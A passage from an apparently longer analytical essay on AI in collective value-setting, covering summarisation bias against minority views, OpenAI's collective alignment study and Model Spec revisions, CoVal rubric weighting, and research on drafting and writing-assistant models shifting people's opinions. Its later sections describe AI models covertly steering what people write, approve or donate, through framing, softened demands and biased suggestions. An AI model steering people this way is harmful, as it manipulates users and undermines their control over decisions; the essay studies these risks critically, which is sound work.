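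Some gap is also expected, because a summary that covers views in proportion to their support will cover rare views less, and some of the unusual opinions may have been off topic. The study didn't include human summarisers either, and Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that civil servants also lose information and introduce bias when they process large consultations. The result is still worrying because the average gap stayed between 0.031 and 0.040 across all the models, from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5. A more capable model may therefore not solve the problem unless somebody changes the task.

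Scores rose as the number of opinions the models read increased to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take this as a failure to use larger inputs. It could also be encouraging, since the average person was represented about as well in a summary of 300 opinions as in one of 100.

### Does it matter where an opinion comes in the pile?

Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to the order of the input among their findings, but their own test doesn't support this. They gave two models 500 or 1,000 comments and checked whether representativeness depended on a comment's position. The scores went up and down with no consistent pattern.

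Speaking order did matter when models summarised European Parliament debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 debates containing 1,242 speeches. They used another model to extract what each summary said about each speaker and compared it with the original speech. Most of the models covered speakers in the middle of a debate less well, and two small models left many of those speakers out. GPT-5 showed the least sign of this pattern.

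The results may differ because a loss means something different in each case. When a summary doesn't name a speaker, that counts as a loss even if a colleague made the same argument. With public comments, a model can skip some that express a common view and still include the view from others. But if it skips the only comment that expresses a view, that view is lost, and an average over all comments could easily hide the loss.

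Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle by having the models summarise each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal, combine the material under each heading, and then write the final summary. This is encouraging for the Habermas Machine researchers' idea of drafting in stages, although earlier work found that dividing a text at arbitrary points can make summaries worse.

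The summaries also included less of what speakers of languages with less online text had said, even when the models worked from official English translations. Most of the models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. One small model's original summaries omitted so many people from every party that this political gap became visible only after the researchers had dealt with speaking order. Organisers who fix one kind of omission should therefore check again for others.

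### Building fairness in word by word

The Habermas Machine has to fit a whole group's opinions into one statement, which is harder on minorities than a slate. Its simulated election doesn't protect them either, since under the Schulze method a draft that most members rank first will always win. The critique stage gives dissenters another chance to influence the statement, and Tessler and colleagues reported that the revised statements took up criticisms from the minority. But nothing ensures that the drafts vary, so a minority might find nothing it likes in any of them.

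*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* proposes to bring fairness in earlier, while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The method gives each participant a stand-in, which is a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and asks how likely each stand-in would be to write the next token. It then searches for the statement that does best for the worst-off participant:

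score(*X*) = minᵢ Σₜ log πᵢ(*a*ₜ | *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

Here *a*ₜ is the *t*-th token of statement *X*, and πᵢ is the probability person *i*'s stand-in assigns to that token. Suppose the text so far is "The AI should tell the truth" and the next word could be "always" or "unless". One participant's stand-in assigns 60% to "always" and 20% to "unless", and another's assigns 5% to "always" and 30% to "unless". The lowest probability is 5% for "always" and 20% for "unless", so the method prefers "unless".

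Choosing one word at a time in this way can produce evasive text, because a bland word is often the least objectionable next step. The method therefore either looks several words ahead or extends a few promising sentences at once, so it can produce a phrase that starts controversially but becomes acceptable once qualified.

On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the researchers measured how improbable each statement was to the stand-in that liked it least. Lower is better, and a score of 3 means the stand-in gave each token a probability of about one in three on average. The best search method scored 2.87, picking the best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.35, and the original Habermas Machine statements scored 15.69. The comparison strongly favours the search method because it optimised the same measure the researchers used to judge it. The original statements also came from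 a different model, so their style alone could have made them look improbable. No people rated the results, and the researchers describe the link between these probabilities and people's ratings as still somewhat low.

The method has a formal guarantee only when it picks a statement by lottery. The guarantee is that no group could take its share of the probability, say 30% for 30% of the people, and use it to make some members better off and none worse off. But calculating the lottery means considering every statement the search allows, and the researchers tested it with only three choices at each of four steps, or 81 possible texts. In every version, a base model proposes the tokens. One of the searches considered only the two most likely tokens at each step, so a word the base model ranked lower could not appear, however much a participant wanted it.

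### When a model widens the ballot

A model is most likely to add views when participants give it a lot of information and the procedure requires it to write for particular groups. The abortion pilot did both, and produced a middle position as well as the familiar opposing ones. A rare view is much less likely to appear if the model is asked for a single summary, however capable the model is, and telling it to be fair seems to help little. Small groups can also be left out if the slate is short. With only five statements, a group of 15% is too small to be entitled to one, and an organiser might not notice the gap, because the average rating can be high even when a few people find nothing that fits their views.

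Using one model both to write statements and to predict people's reactions to them carries a further risk. If GPT-4o misunderstands an unusual opinion, it may fail to write a statement for the people who hold it and also wrongly predict that they will be happy with another one. The two errors then hide each other, so the slate looks more complete than it is.

Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions that would catch some of these errors. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the model's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group that the slate had failed to represent. Otherwise, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate from the statements people had voted on. Participants would again have to vote on a large pool of statements, and the process would still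 miss any view that neither the model nor a participant had put into words. But participants could correct the model's omissions in their own words, which none of the pilots allowed.

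## What did OpenAI find when participants and models both wrote criteria?

Konya's team had a model turn the public's answers into rules. OpenAI's August 2025 study started from examples instead. About 1,000 people ranked model-written answers, rated some ready-made criteria and could add their own. OpenAI used the results first to revise its Model Spec and later to build a public dataset of criteria. People and models both contributed to the wording each time.

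### Ranking answers instead of reading the Spec

The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. It gave each person 5 to 20 prompts, which were requests from an imaginary user, such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" The prompts covered twelve principles in the Spec that people might reasonably dispute, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation.

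Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. They then rated six rubric items, which are written criteria for what a good answer to that prompt should do or avoid. Ratings ran from −10 to 10, and a negative rating meant "avoid this". Participants could also write and rate their own items.

A model produced varied answers by generating different opinions about the ideal response and writing answers to match them. Participants therefore had a real choice, but only among answers based on opinions the model had generated. As with the Habermas Machine, a ranking alone could not show that a participant disliked every answer. Participants could express that in an explanation or a new rubric item.

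OpenAI then checked whether participants disagreed with the Spec, which they had not read. It built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering) instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

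The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so the ranker may agree with people partly because it has learned what they like, whatever the Spec says. Running the same model without the Spec would have helped show how much of the agreement came from that training. The Spec is also vague enough to support more than one ranking. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in many ways.

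### Two ways of drafting a change

OpenAI tried an automated and a human-led way of turning disagreements into new wording for the Spec.

In the *fully-automated loop*, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, and proposed changes to the Spec. The procedure then tested the proposals with the ranker and selected those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In one version the model read large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and in another it read one conversation at a time, so that it could reason about details more closely. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

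In the *human-first loop*, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the intent of each change. The automated route also depended on a model, but it tested each change by its effect on rankings.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated loop missed. This is OpenAI's only example, so it doesn't show how often people outperform the automated loop. Models have also become much more capable since.

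But a more capable model might not solve the problem, because the selection test may be part of the cause. The automated loop favoured changes that improved agreement with the rankings. A rule about a rare situation can improve agreement on only a few rankings, even if a life depends on it, so the loop may select a minor rule that affects hundreds of conversations instead. The procedure would also need some way to give more weight to serious cases.

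The human-led route has the opposite problem, because someone has to read everything. A thousand people reviewing up to 20 prompts each can produce 20,000 rankings with explanations, and OpenAI expects this route to work poorly as the number of participants grows. Testing takes even more work, since trying 100 possible changes on 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 new rankings, and OpenAI estimates the real number is in the hundreds of thousands. The employees who know what each rule is supposed to mean could not produce that many. A model can, but it relies on its own interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might give different results.

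OpenAI "did not directly validate" the final proposals from either route with participants, and concedes that finding out what they wanted would mean asking them about each change and its effects. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on sentences that resembled the final principles, but OpenAI's participants did not vote on any sentence of the Spec. A person who ranks a blunt answer above a cautious one might value bluntness, or might just have liked the blunt answer's example. The drafter has to guess which, and how far the preference extends beyond that conversation.

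### What reached the Spec

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. The researchers kept rewriting the proposals by hand during the review.

One change OpenAI adopted concerned political content. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording before and after. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new version allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", about any topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new wording appears almost unchanged in the edition of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October.

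The change mostly clarified a permission that already existed. Many participants had wanted OpenAI to go further and allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed this until it had done more work on safeguards, and the October 2025 Spec still barred erotica in most contexts.

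I think both decisions are defensible. Participants judged one answer at a time and had little reason to think about mass manipulation or child safety. But staff made the final decision on the most contentious requests, whoever drafted the proposals.

Two other passages in the October 2025 Spec resemble the study's findings. The first tells the model to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user never mentions suicide. The second is an example in which a user asks for a critique of "conversion therapy" and the model criticises it as lacking scientific validity instead of refusing. Neither passage mentions the survey, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for including them.

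In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI also changed some default behaviours and removed much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

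The political rule has probably survived in substance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red-line principles and fundamentally the same hierarchy of instructions. The 2025 rule was at the top of that hierarchy, where neither developers nor users can override it. Its exact wording is less certain to have survived, because OpenAI moved or reworded many passages.

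Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and had described the removed text as style guidance. Deciding whether a sentence expresses a value or a style is also part of drafting, and OpenAI made that decision here. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment as one way the public can give feedback, but describes the writing as an internal process. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments gives final approval.

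### Participants' criteria beside ready-made ones

Rubric items offer some evidence of why people preferred certain answers, which rankings alone don't show. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the items from the August study as a dataset in two versions.

The *full* set has about 15,000 items for 986 prompts. Language models first removed items that were unclear, irrelevant, self-contradictory or not criteria, such as "+1" and "I like this". The remaining items still include spelling mistakes and disagreements. On average, each prompt has 15.4 items and responses from about 17 participants.

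The *core* set has at most four items per prompt. To make it, a model and human reviewers first reworded the items so that all had positive weight, for example by turning a fault into an instruction to avoid it. They then merged redundant items and selected those with the highest average ratings, as long as they were compatible.

Participants wrote only some of the items in CoVal, which stands for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics". If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made items, and all six remained after cleaning, participants wrote about nine of the 15.4 items on an average prompt, or roughly 60%. On the same assumptions, slightly more than half the people who saw a prompt contributed a usable item, which is a good response to an optional task.

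OpenAI has not said who or what wrote the other 40%. The August report calls them "pre-written" and Hitzig and colleagues call them "pre-generated", which suggests a language model. The number of items also suggests a model. Writing six for each of 986 prompts, almost 6,000 in total, would have been tedious for staff, who were already using models to write the answers.

The hyphens in the published examples are another small clue to who wrote them. Polished items contain words such as "real‑world" and "one‑sided" with a non-breaking hyphen, which people rarely type. The same character appears in several core items, which a model helped to write, while a clumsier item about people who are "less-well off" has an ordinary hyphen. A model probably wrote most of the ready-made items, but the evidence is not conclusive, because an employee might have edited a model's list and a participant could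 have pasted in text from a chatbot.

### How much a participant's item counts

Hitzig and colleagues use the items to score a chatbot's answers. With the full set, the score is:

score = Σ (*r*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ^¼) / highest achievable score

The sum covers every item *i* that the answer satisfies, where *r*ᵢ is the item's average rating and *n*ᵢ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives more weight to items with more raters, but with diminishing returns. An item needs 16 raters to count twice as much as an item with one rater and the same average, and 81 to count three times as much.

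The formula does not mention authorship, but authorship largely determines *n*. Participants never saw each other's items, so each participant's item has exactly one rater, the person who wrote it. A ready-made item on a typical prompt has about 16. Here are some invented ratings:

| Item | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant's item | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| A ready-made item that everyone likes | 8 | 16 | 16 |
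| A ready-made item with a lukewarm average | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| A ready-made item that half rate 8 and half rate −8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

A ready-made item counts twice as much as any other item with the same rating. If all the items on an average prompt had the same rating, the six ready-made ones, about 39% of the items, would have about 56% of the total weight.

Some discount is reasonable, because one person's opinion is weak evidence of what the other 16 think. But participants' items also have an advantage, because the people who wrote them presumably rate them highly and nobody else can lower the average. An item that half the participants would have hated still contributes its full 8, whereas a ready-made item that divided people the same way contributes nothing.

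Repetition also helps participants' items, because the full set keeps items that say much the same thing. If five people separately write the same criterion and each rate it 8, an answer that satisfies it gains 40 points, compared with 16 for a popular ready-made item. The full set therefore preserves evidence of popularity that merging removed from Anthropic's public constitution. This is partly by accident, since the participants could not know that others had made the same point.

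Letting a few other participants rate each new item would have fixed most of this. It would have taken more of their time, but a few ratings would have been enough to tell an eccentric demand from a popular one that the ready-made list had missed.

With the core set, an answer's score is the share of items it satisfies. If the set has four items, each counts for a quarter of the score, no matter who wrote it or how many people rated it. A single participant's idea can therefore gain a lot of influence if it gets into the core.

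### Thirteen criteria become four

The prompt about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, has thirteen items in the full set and four in the core. The published lists do not link the core items to those in the full set, but most matches are clear from the content.

| Full set | Core set | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use data from pilots and academic studies; use statistics from other countries; say where basic income has been tried | Cite evidence from pilots and studies, including international results | Merged, with little lost |
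| Give both sides so that users can decide; cover positives and negatives for the response "to come to its conclusion" | Present pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion" | Merged; only the user now reaches a conclusion |
| Treat reduced work incentives as "a serious consideration"; consider a payment that prevents starvation but leaves a reason to work | Discuss effects on work, including how subsistence-level payments "can preserve incentives" | Merged and softened |
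| Hints that poorer people are lazy (rated negatively) | Do not imply that poorer people are lazy | Reworded as an instruction |
| Stay neutral unless there is "overwhelming evidence" either way | – | Dropped |
| Explain how and why the idea arose | – | Dropped |
| Avoid moral or policy points unrelated to the economy | – | Dropped |

The item on work incentives changed the most. In the full set, one item requires the answer to take seriously the possibility that basic income discourages work, and another suggests a smaller payment that would avoid this. The core item combines the two and leaves out the word "serious". The drafter added no new ideas, but someone sceptical of basic income might feel that the merged item had weakened their point.

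The core also settles a disagreement about the model's role. One item would have let the model take a position if the evidence were overwhelming, and another seems to require the response to reach a conclusion. The core includes neither in that form. The participants' average rating for a one-sided stance was negative, so the core probably reflects what most of them wanted. But "follow the evidence" and "let the user decide" are different principles, and someone who read only the core would not know that anyone had proposed the first.

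The awkward phrasing of the item about laziness suggests that a participant wrote it. If so, one person's wording, which had a single rater and little weight in the full set, accounts for a quarter of the score in the core.

The other published examples contain similar changes. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one item in the full set requires the model to "explicitly assess" effects on gender equality, including benefits and harms for women. In the core, the model only has to "mention" them. The core also omits an item about patriarchal power, one requiring Islamic context and one against unrequested religious commentary. The last two conflict, and leaving both out avoids the conflict but ignores what both sides asked for. The core still includes a suggestion to use simple analogies as one of its four items.

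Rewording can also make a criterion stricter. For a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, the full set has a criterion against "endorsing or repeating" sexist stereotypes. The core version is an instruction to challenge them, so an answer that doesn't mention the stereotype meets the original criterion but fails the reworded one.

The compatibility check seems to have missed some tensions, even with human review. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core item requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, while another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that some items for this prompt may be culturally loaded, and point out that critics can remove an item and see whether the models' scores change. This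 is probably the best argument for publishing the criteria, since a simple ranking of answers would not allow such a test.

### Why the short version did as well as the long one

Hitzig and colleagues tested both sets on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 had not. For each prompt, participants ranked three answers:

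- the answer that the original participants had ranked highest
- a rewrite of it to satisfy up to three more items from the full set
- a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity, without the items

The researchers combined the participants' rankings into one for each prompt, then checked how often the scores put a pair of answers in the same order. The full set matched the combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the core set on 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both matched individual participants' rankings less often, at a little over 60%. This is unsurprising, since people disagree with each other and averaging removes much of that variation.

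The near-tie shows that four tidy criteria can predict an average ranking about as well as fifteen messy ones, which is useful to a developer who wants a short checklist for comparing answers.

It is much weaker evidence that the core preserves what people said. All three answers to a prompt came from the same original, so they may not have differed on the points that the core had dropped. For example, if none of the answers about basic income took a side, dropping the item about overwhelming evidence could not affect their ranking. The two sets put 90% of pairs in the same order, so one had few chances to do better than the other. The target was also an average ranking, so a core that ignored a minority's demands would match it almost as well. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

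On the four original answers, which varied more, the full set agreed with the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core on 58%. The full set's lead is small, and the same people had supplied both the items and the rankings. Both figures are lower than the earlier 75% and 76%, which suggests that agreement depends heavily on which answers people compared.

Both sets mix participants' items with ready-made ones, so neither test compared the two. Organisers therefore can't tell from the result whether the participants' writing improved the predictions. Anyone with the full dataset should be able to find out by scoring the answers using only items with a single rater, which are almost certainly the participants' own, and then again using the rest.

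### Did the ready-made items shape what people wrote?

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made items "may anchor responses" or miss concerns that matter to participants. Anchoring means staying close to whatever one saw first. For example, someone who has just rated an item about citing pilot studies may write another item about evidence and not consider other topics.

The design makes this likely. Before writing their own items, participants had read four answers from a model and six ready-made items, but nothing that other participants had written. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers' seed statements gradually became a small part of the list as the public added to it, whereas every participant in OpenAI's study started from the organisers' examples alone. The items that the researchers removed, such as "Yes" and "+1", also suggest that some people used the writing box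 to comment on the list in front of them.

In the basic-income example, several items repeat the demand for real-world evidence, which may be due to anchoring or may just be an obvious thing to ask for. Other items, such as the one about hinting that poorer people are lazy, seem to be independent contributions. Anchoring is less likely to have affected the rankings than the written items, because participants ranked the answers to each prompt before they saw its criteria. Criteria from earlier prompts could still have influenced the rankings.

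The ready-made items, like the seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI, helped people with an unfamiliar task. An organiser could keep most of that benefit by showing examples from an unrelated prompt, or by asking people to write their own criteria before they see the list. Randomly assigning participants to write before or after seeing the list would show how much it influenced them.

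## Can a drafting model steer a result that people freely vote for?

Participants in OpenAI's study could at least add their own criteria. When a model writes every candidate statement, people can still reject those they dislike, so the model can't impose a principle that most of them oppose. But several different statements could usually win the same vote, and people see only the ones the model drafts. The model can therefore steer the result within the range of statements that voters would accept, which can be wide.

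### Five ways to change what people approve

Suppose a company asks what its AI companion should do about users who talk to it for hours every day. One participant wants it to end the chat after two hours. Another thinks adults may spend their time as they like. A third says the company profits when people get hooked and shouldn't design the product to hook them. The table shows five statements a model could draft from these invented answers.

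| What the drafter does | Statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a view out | "The AI should end a chat after two hours unless an adult chooses to continue" | Nothing about the company's design |
| Chooses the conflict | "The AI should balance users' freedom against their health" | The third participant saw a conflict between users and the company |
| Adds a reason | "The AI should end chats after two hours, because long sessions harm sleep" | Nobody mentioned sleep |
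| Softens a demand | "The AI should consider mentioning breaks during long chats" | A limit became a possible reminder |
| Moves to general wording | "The AI should support healthy and responsible use" | No stated limit, freedom or duty |

Voters have little chance of correcting the first two. The third participant may well approve a statement about freedom and health, having no objection to what it says, and the result won't show that a complaint is missing. Choosing the conflict is probably the more powerful of the two. Once the ballot is about how much freedom users should have, people can vote for more or less of it, but no outcome will restrict the company.

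A reason that a drafting model adds to a principle can matter later, when a developer trains a model on a document that explains its values. For example, a model that has learned to end long chats so that users can sleep may not end one at noon. The added reason looks harmless during the vote because people vote mainly on what the principle demands.

A drafting model can steer the result by softening proposals, because voters often prefer a weak rule to none. Someone who wanted a two-hour limit may vote for a reminder if the limit isn't on the ballot, and the tally won't show that they wanted more than a reminder.

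A good human editor does most of these things too. Any compromise softens somebody's demand, and a short list has to leave something out. A drafter can also steer the result without an agenda, because a habit of mild phrasing has the same effect as a plan to weaken the rules. Individual inputs may steer it as well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines how they can disproportionately sway a model's summary.

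### A statement that nearly everyone accepts

People who disagree can still vote overwhelmingly for the same statement if its wording is general enough. As an example with invented votes, suppose two opinion groups vote on how a chatbot should handle political questions. The scoring rule, taken from Collective Constitutional AI, multiplies the groups' approval rates, and a statement needs a score of 0.723 to pass.

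| Statement | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant: "Give the arguments on both sides" | 90% | 78% | 0.70 |
| Participant: "Never tell the user which side is right" | 95% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Participant: "Say which side has the better evidence" | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Model: "Handle political questions in a balanced, evidence-based and respectful way" | 96% | 94% | 0.90 |

Only the model's statement passes. Suppose a user then asks whether the city should introduce rent control. One answer sets out the case for each side and leaves the decision to the user. Another describes the same arguments politely but concludes that the research counts against rent control and advises the user to oppose it. Both are balanced, evidence-based and respectful in some ordinary sense. The second participant's rule would have forbidden the second answer, while the third participant's would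 have favoured it.

The model that trains on the principle therefore chooses between the answers when both fit, and its choice depends on its existing tendencies. Training then reinforces those tendencies under a principle that more than nine in ten people in each group approved.

Without the model's draft, no statement would have passed and the constitution would have left the choice to the model anyway. But the organisers would have seen that half of Group A refused to support what nine-tenths of Group B wanted, and they could have asked a follow-up question or tried to write a specific compromise. The 0.90 makes both steps seem unnecessary.

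A vague statement that wins the vote can also push out specific ones if organisers cap the number of ideas, as Anthropic's researchers did with a limit of 95. "Balanced, evidence-based and respectful" could count as three ideas, leaving three fewer places for statements near the cut-off.

People write vague statements without a model's help. The American public's constitution, for example, includes a principle favouring the response with "the most good qualities". *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas. Its scoring guide uses the example of "the wage should be fair", a vague statement that may win high support but still deserve a low score for quality, so the guide scores quality separately from popularity. This is advice to scorers, and *Agora* gives no measurement of how often vague statements win.

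Dong and colleagues found no broader support for ambiguous statements, so the gap in the example is probably larger than most real ones. However, if vague drafts do even slightly better on average for some question, a system that writes many drafts and selects the one with the highest predicted approval will tend to favour them. A participant writes one sentence and has no comparable way to find the least objectionable version.

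### Did the Habermas Machine move people's opinions?

The example assumes that voters' opinions stay fixed while the wording changes. A drafter would have more influence if its statements also changed people's opinions, as the Habermas Machine's statements did.

Tessler and colleagues asked people for their position on each issue before and after the discussions. They measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points and one that splits 4 to 1 scores 60. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average, as much as if a fifth of the groups had moved from 3–2 to 4–1 and the rest had not changed. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

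The group statements seem to have caused this change in agreement, because agreement did not change among another 372 people, in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. In the main groups, members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' original positions.

Convergence alone is not evidence that the model steered people. They may have found a good compromise and changed their minds for good reasons. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when people had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general. The worry is that the model, rather than the participants' own views, determined the direction in which everyone moved.

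All groups in the online citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, so their shifts in opinion can be compared. On five questions, there was at least some evidence that separate groups shifted the same way. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three: encouraging national pride (42% to 57%), raising the minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net-zero emissions (75% to 80%). Views on Brexit did not move. Most of these shifts were towards the left, but the one on national pride was not. People who hear the arguments might also move in these directions under any mediator.

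Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements explained the shifts. They used a sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". For each group and question, they counted the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted drafts had moved people, groups with more of these statements should have moved further towards agreement, but the researchers found no significant relationship (*p* = 0.15). They also found no significant relationship when they tested whether majority-leaning statements drew people towards the majority (*p* = 0.37).

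These tests favour the machine, but they are not very sensitive. The first estimated an effect of 0.11, plus or minus about 0.15, so it could have missed a modest effect. The position of a person's text on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in their stated views, and such a noisy measure makes any relationship harder to detect.

More basically, the line measures only how far a text leans towards yes or no. A statement about rent control could sit exactly in the middle and still discuss landlords' rights where the participants had discussed homelessness. Of the five routes, softening is the most likely to show up on the line, while the choice of conflict and the addition of reasons could leave a statement's position unchanged.

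This is still the closest evidence on drafting principles, since a model wrote text from people's opinions and they voted on it. The main differences are that the groups were small and the subjects familiar. Many people have held a view on Brexit for years but have never considered whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinions, and they may be easier to sway on the chatbot question.

### Steering that leaves agreement unchanged

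*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at Google DeepMind that looked at both what groups decided and how far they agreed. In groups of three, 879 participants discussed how to divide a donation budget, with $7,200 of real money at stake across nine charities. In each of three rounds, members proposed a split among three charities, talked by text for five minutes, then each privately gave a final split. They knew that groups with more agreement would have more say over where the money went.

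The first study, with 204 people, compared models from three companies as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. Model facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator and said they felt more included, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. They also reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the model had shifted the money.

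Nobody forced these people to change their allocations, and an organiser who measured only agreement and satisfaction would have concluded that facilitation was pleasant and neutral. The shifts emerged from an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs replication. The models also took part in a live conversation, which gave them more chances to influence people than a drafter has. The main lesson for value-setting is that the approval rate for a finished constitution could stay the same even if its content changed.

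### What happens when an opinionated model helps people write

Researchers have studied this kind of influence most directly with writing assistants. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

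People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the position its suggestions supported, according to 500 independent judges. Haste explains part of this, but people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still showed about half the effect found among the fastest writers. The effect on opinions was smaller. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's suggestions found them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

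Much of the same team ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, and those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words. In the second, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

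These results carry over to drafting principles only in part. The researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong slant, whereas a company's drafting model would presumably have milder leanings. They also measured opinions shortly after the task, so nobody knows how long the change lasts. In the first follow-up experiment, a third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less than those of people who received live suggestions. Voting on a finished draft is more like reading that list. For comparison, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research up to October 2025, cites a study in which a single persuasive message written by AI moved attitudes to a policy by about six percentage points.

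It probably matters a good deal whether participants write their own opinions before they read drafted text. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did, while OpenAI's participants read ready-made criteria before adding their own, which may have anchored them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, takes the same precaution when using AI, and told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that writing down one's own thoughts first at least guarantees that "the seed [of the idea] is mine".

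### How suggestions choose the subject

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 more sessions. The assistant most influenced what people wrote about. People whose assistant favoured social media wrote more about staying connected around the world, while those whose assistant was critical of it wrote more about addiction and bullying. People without an assistant covered a wider range of topics.

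Suggestions influenced even participants who disagreed with them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's positive view of social media argued against its points, so the assistant still determined what their essays were about. Others edited the suggestions they had accepted but kept the framing. One weakened a sentence saying that social media was good for society by removing the word "overall". Participants felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but, as Bhat and colleagues point out, they couldn't choose which suggestions they saw.

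A process that asks people to criticise a model's draft could have the same weakness. Suppose the draft about the AI companion frames the issue as freedom versus health. Most critiques will probably ask for more of one or the other, and the revision will fall somewhere between them. The participant who was worried about the company's profits can still say so, but has to notice that the draft leaves that concern out and ask for an entirely different statement.

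### The direction in which models push

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants that had not been told to be biased. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time. About 10,000 readers judged the results without knowing that AI was involved.

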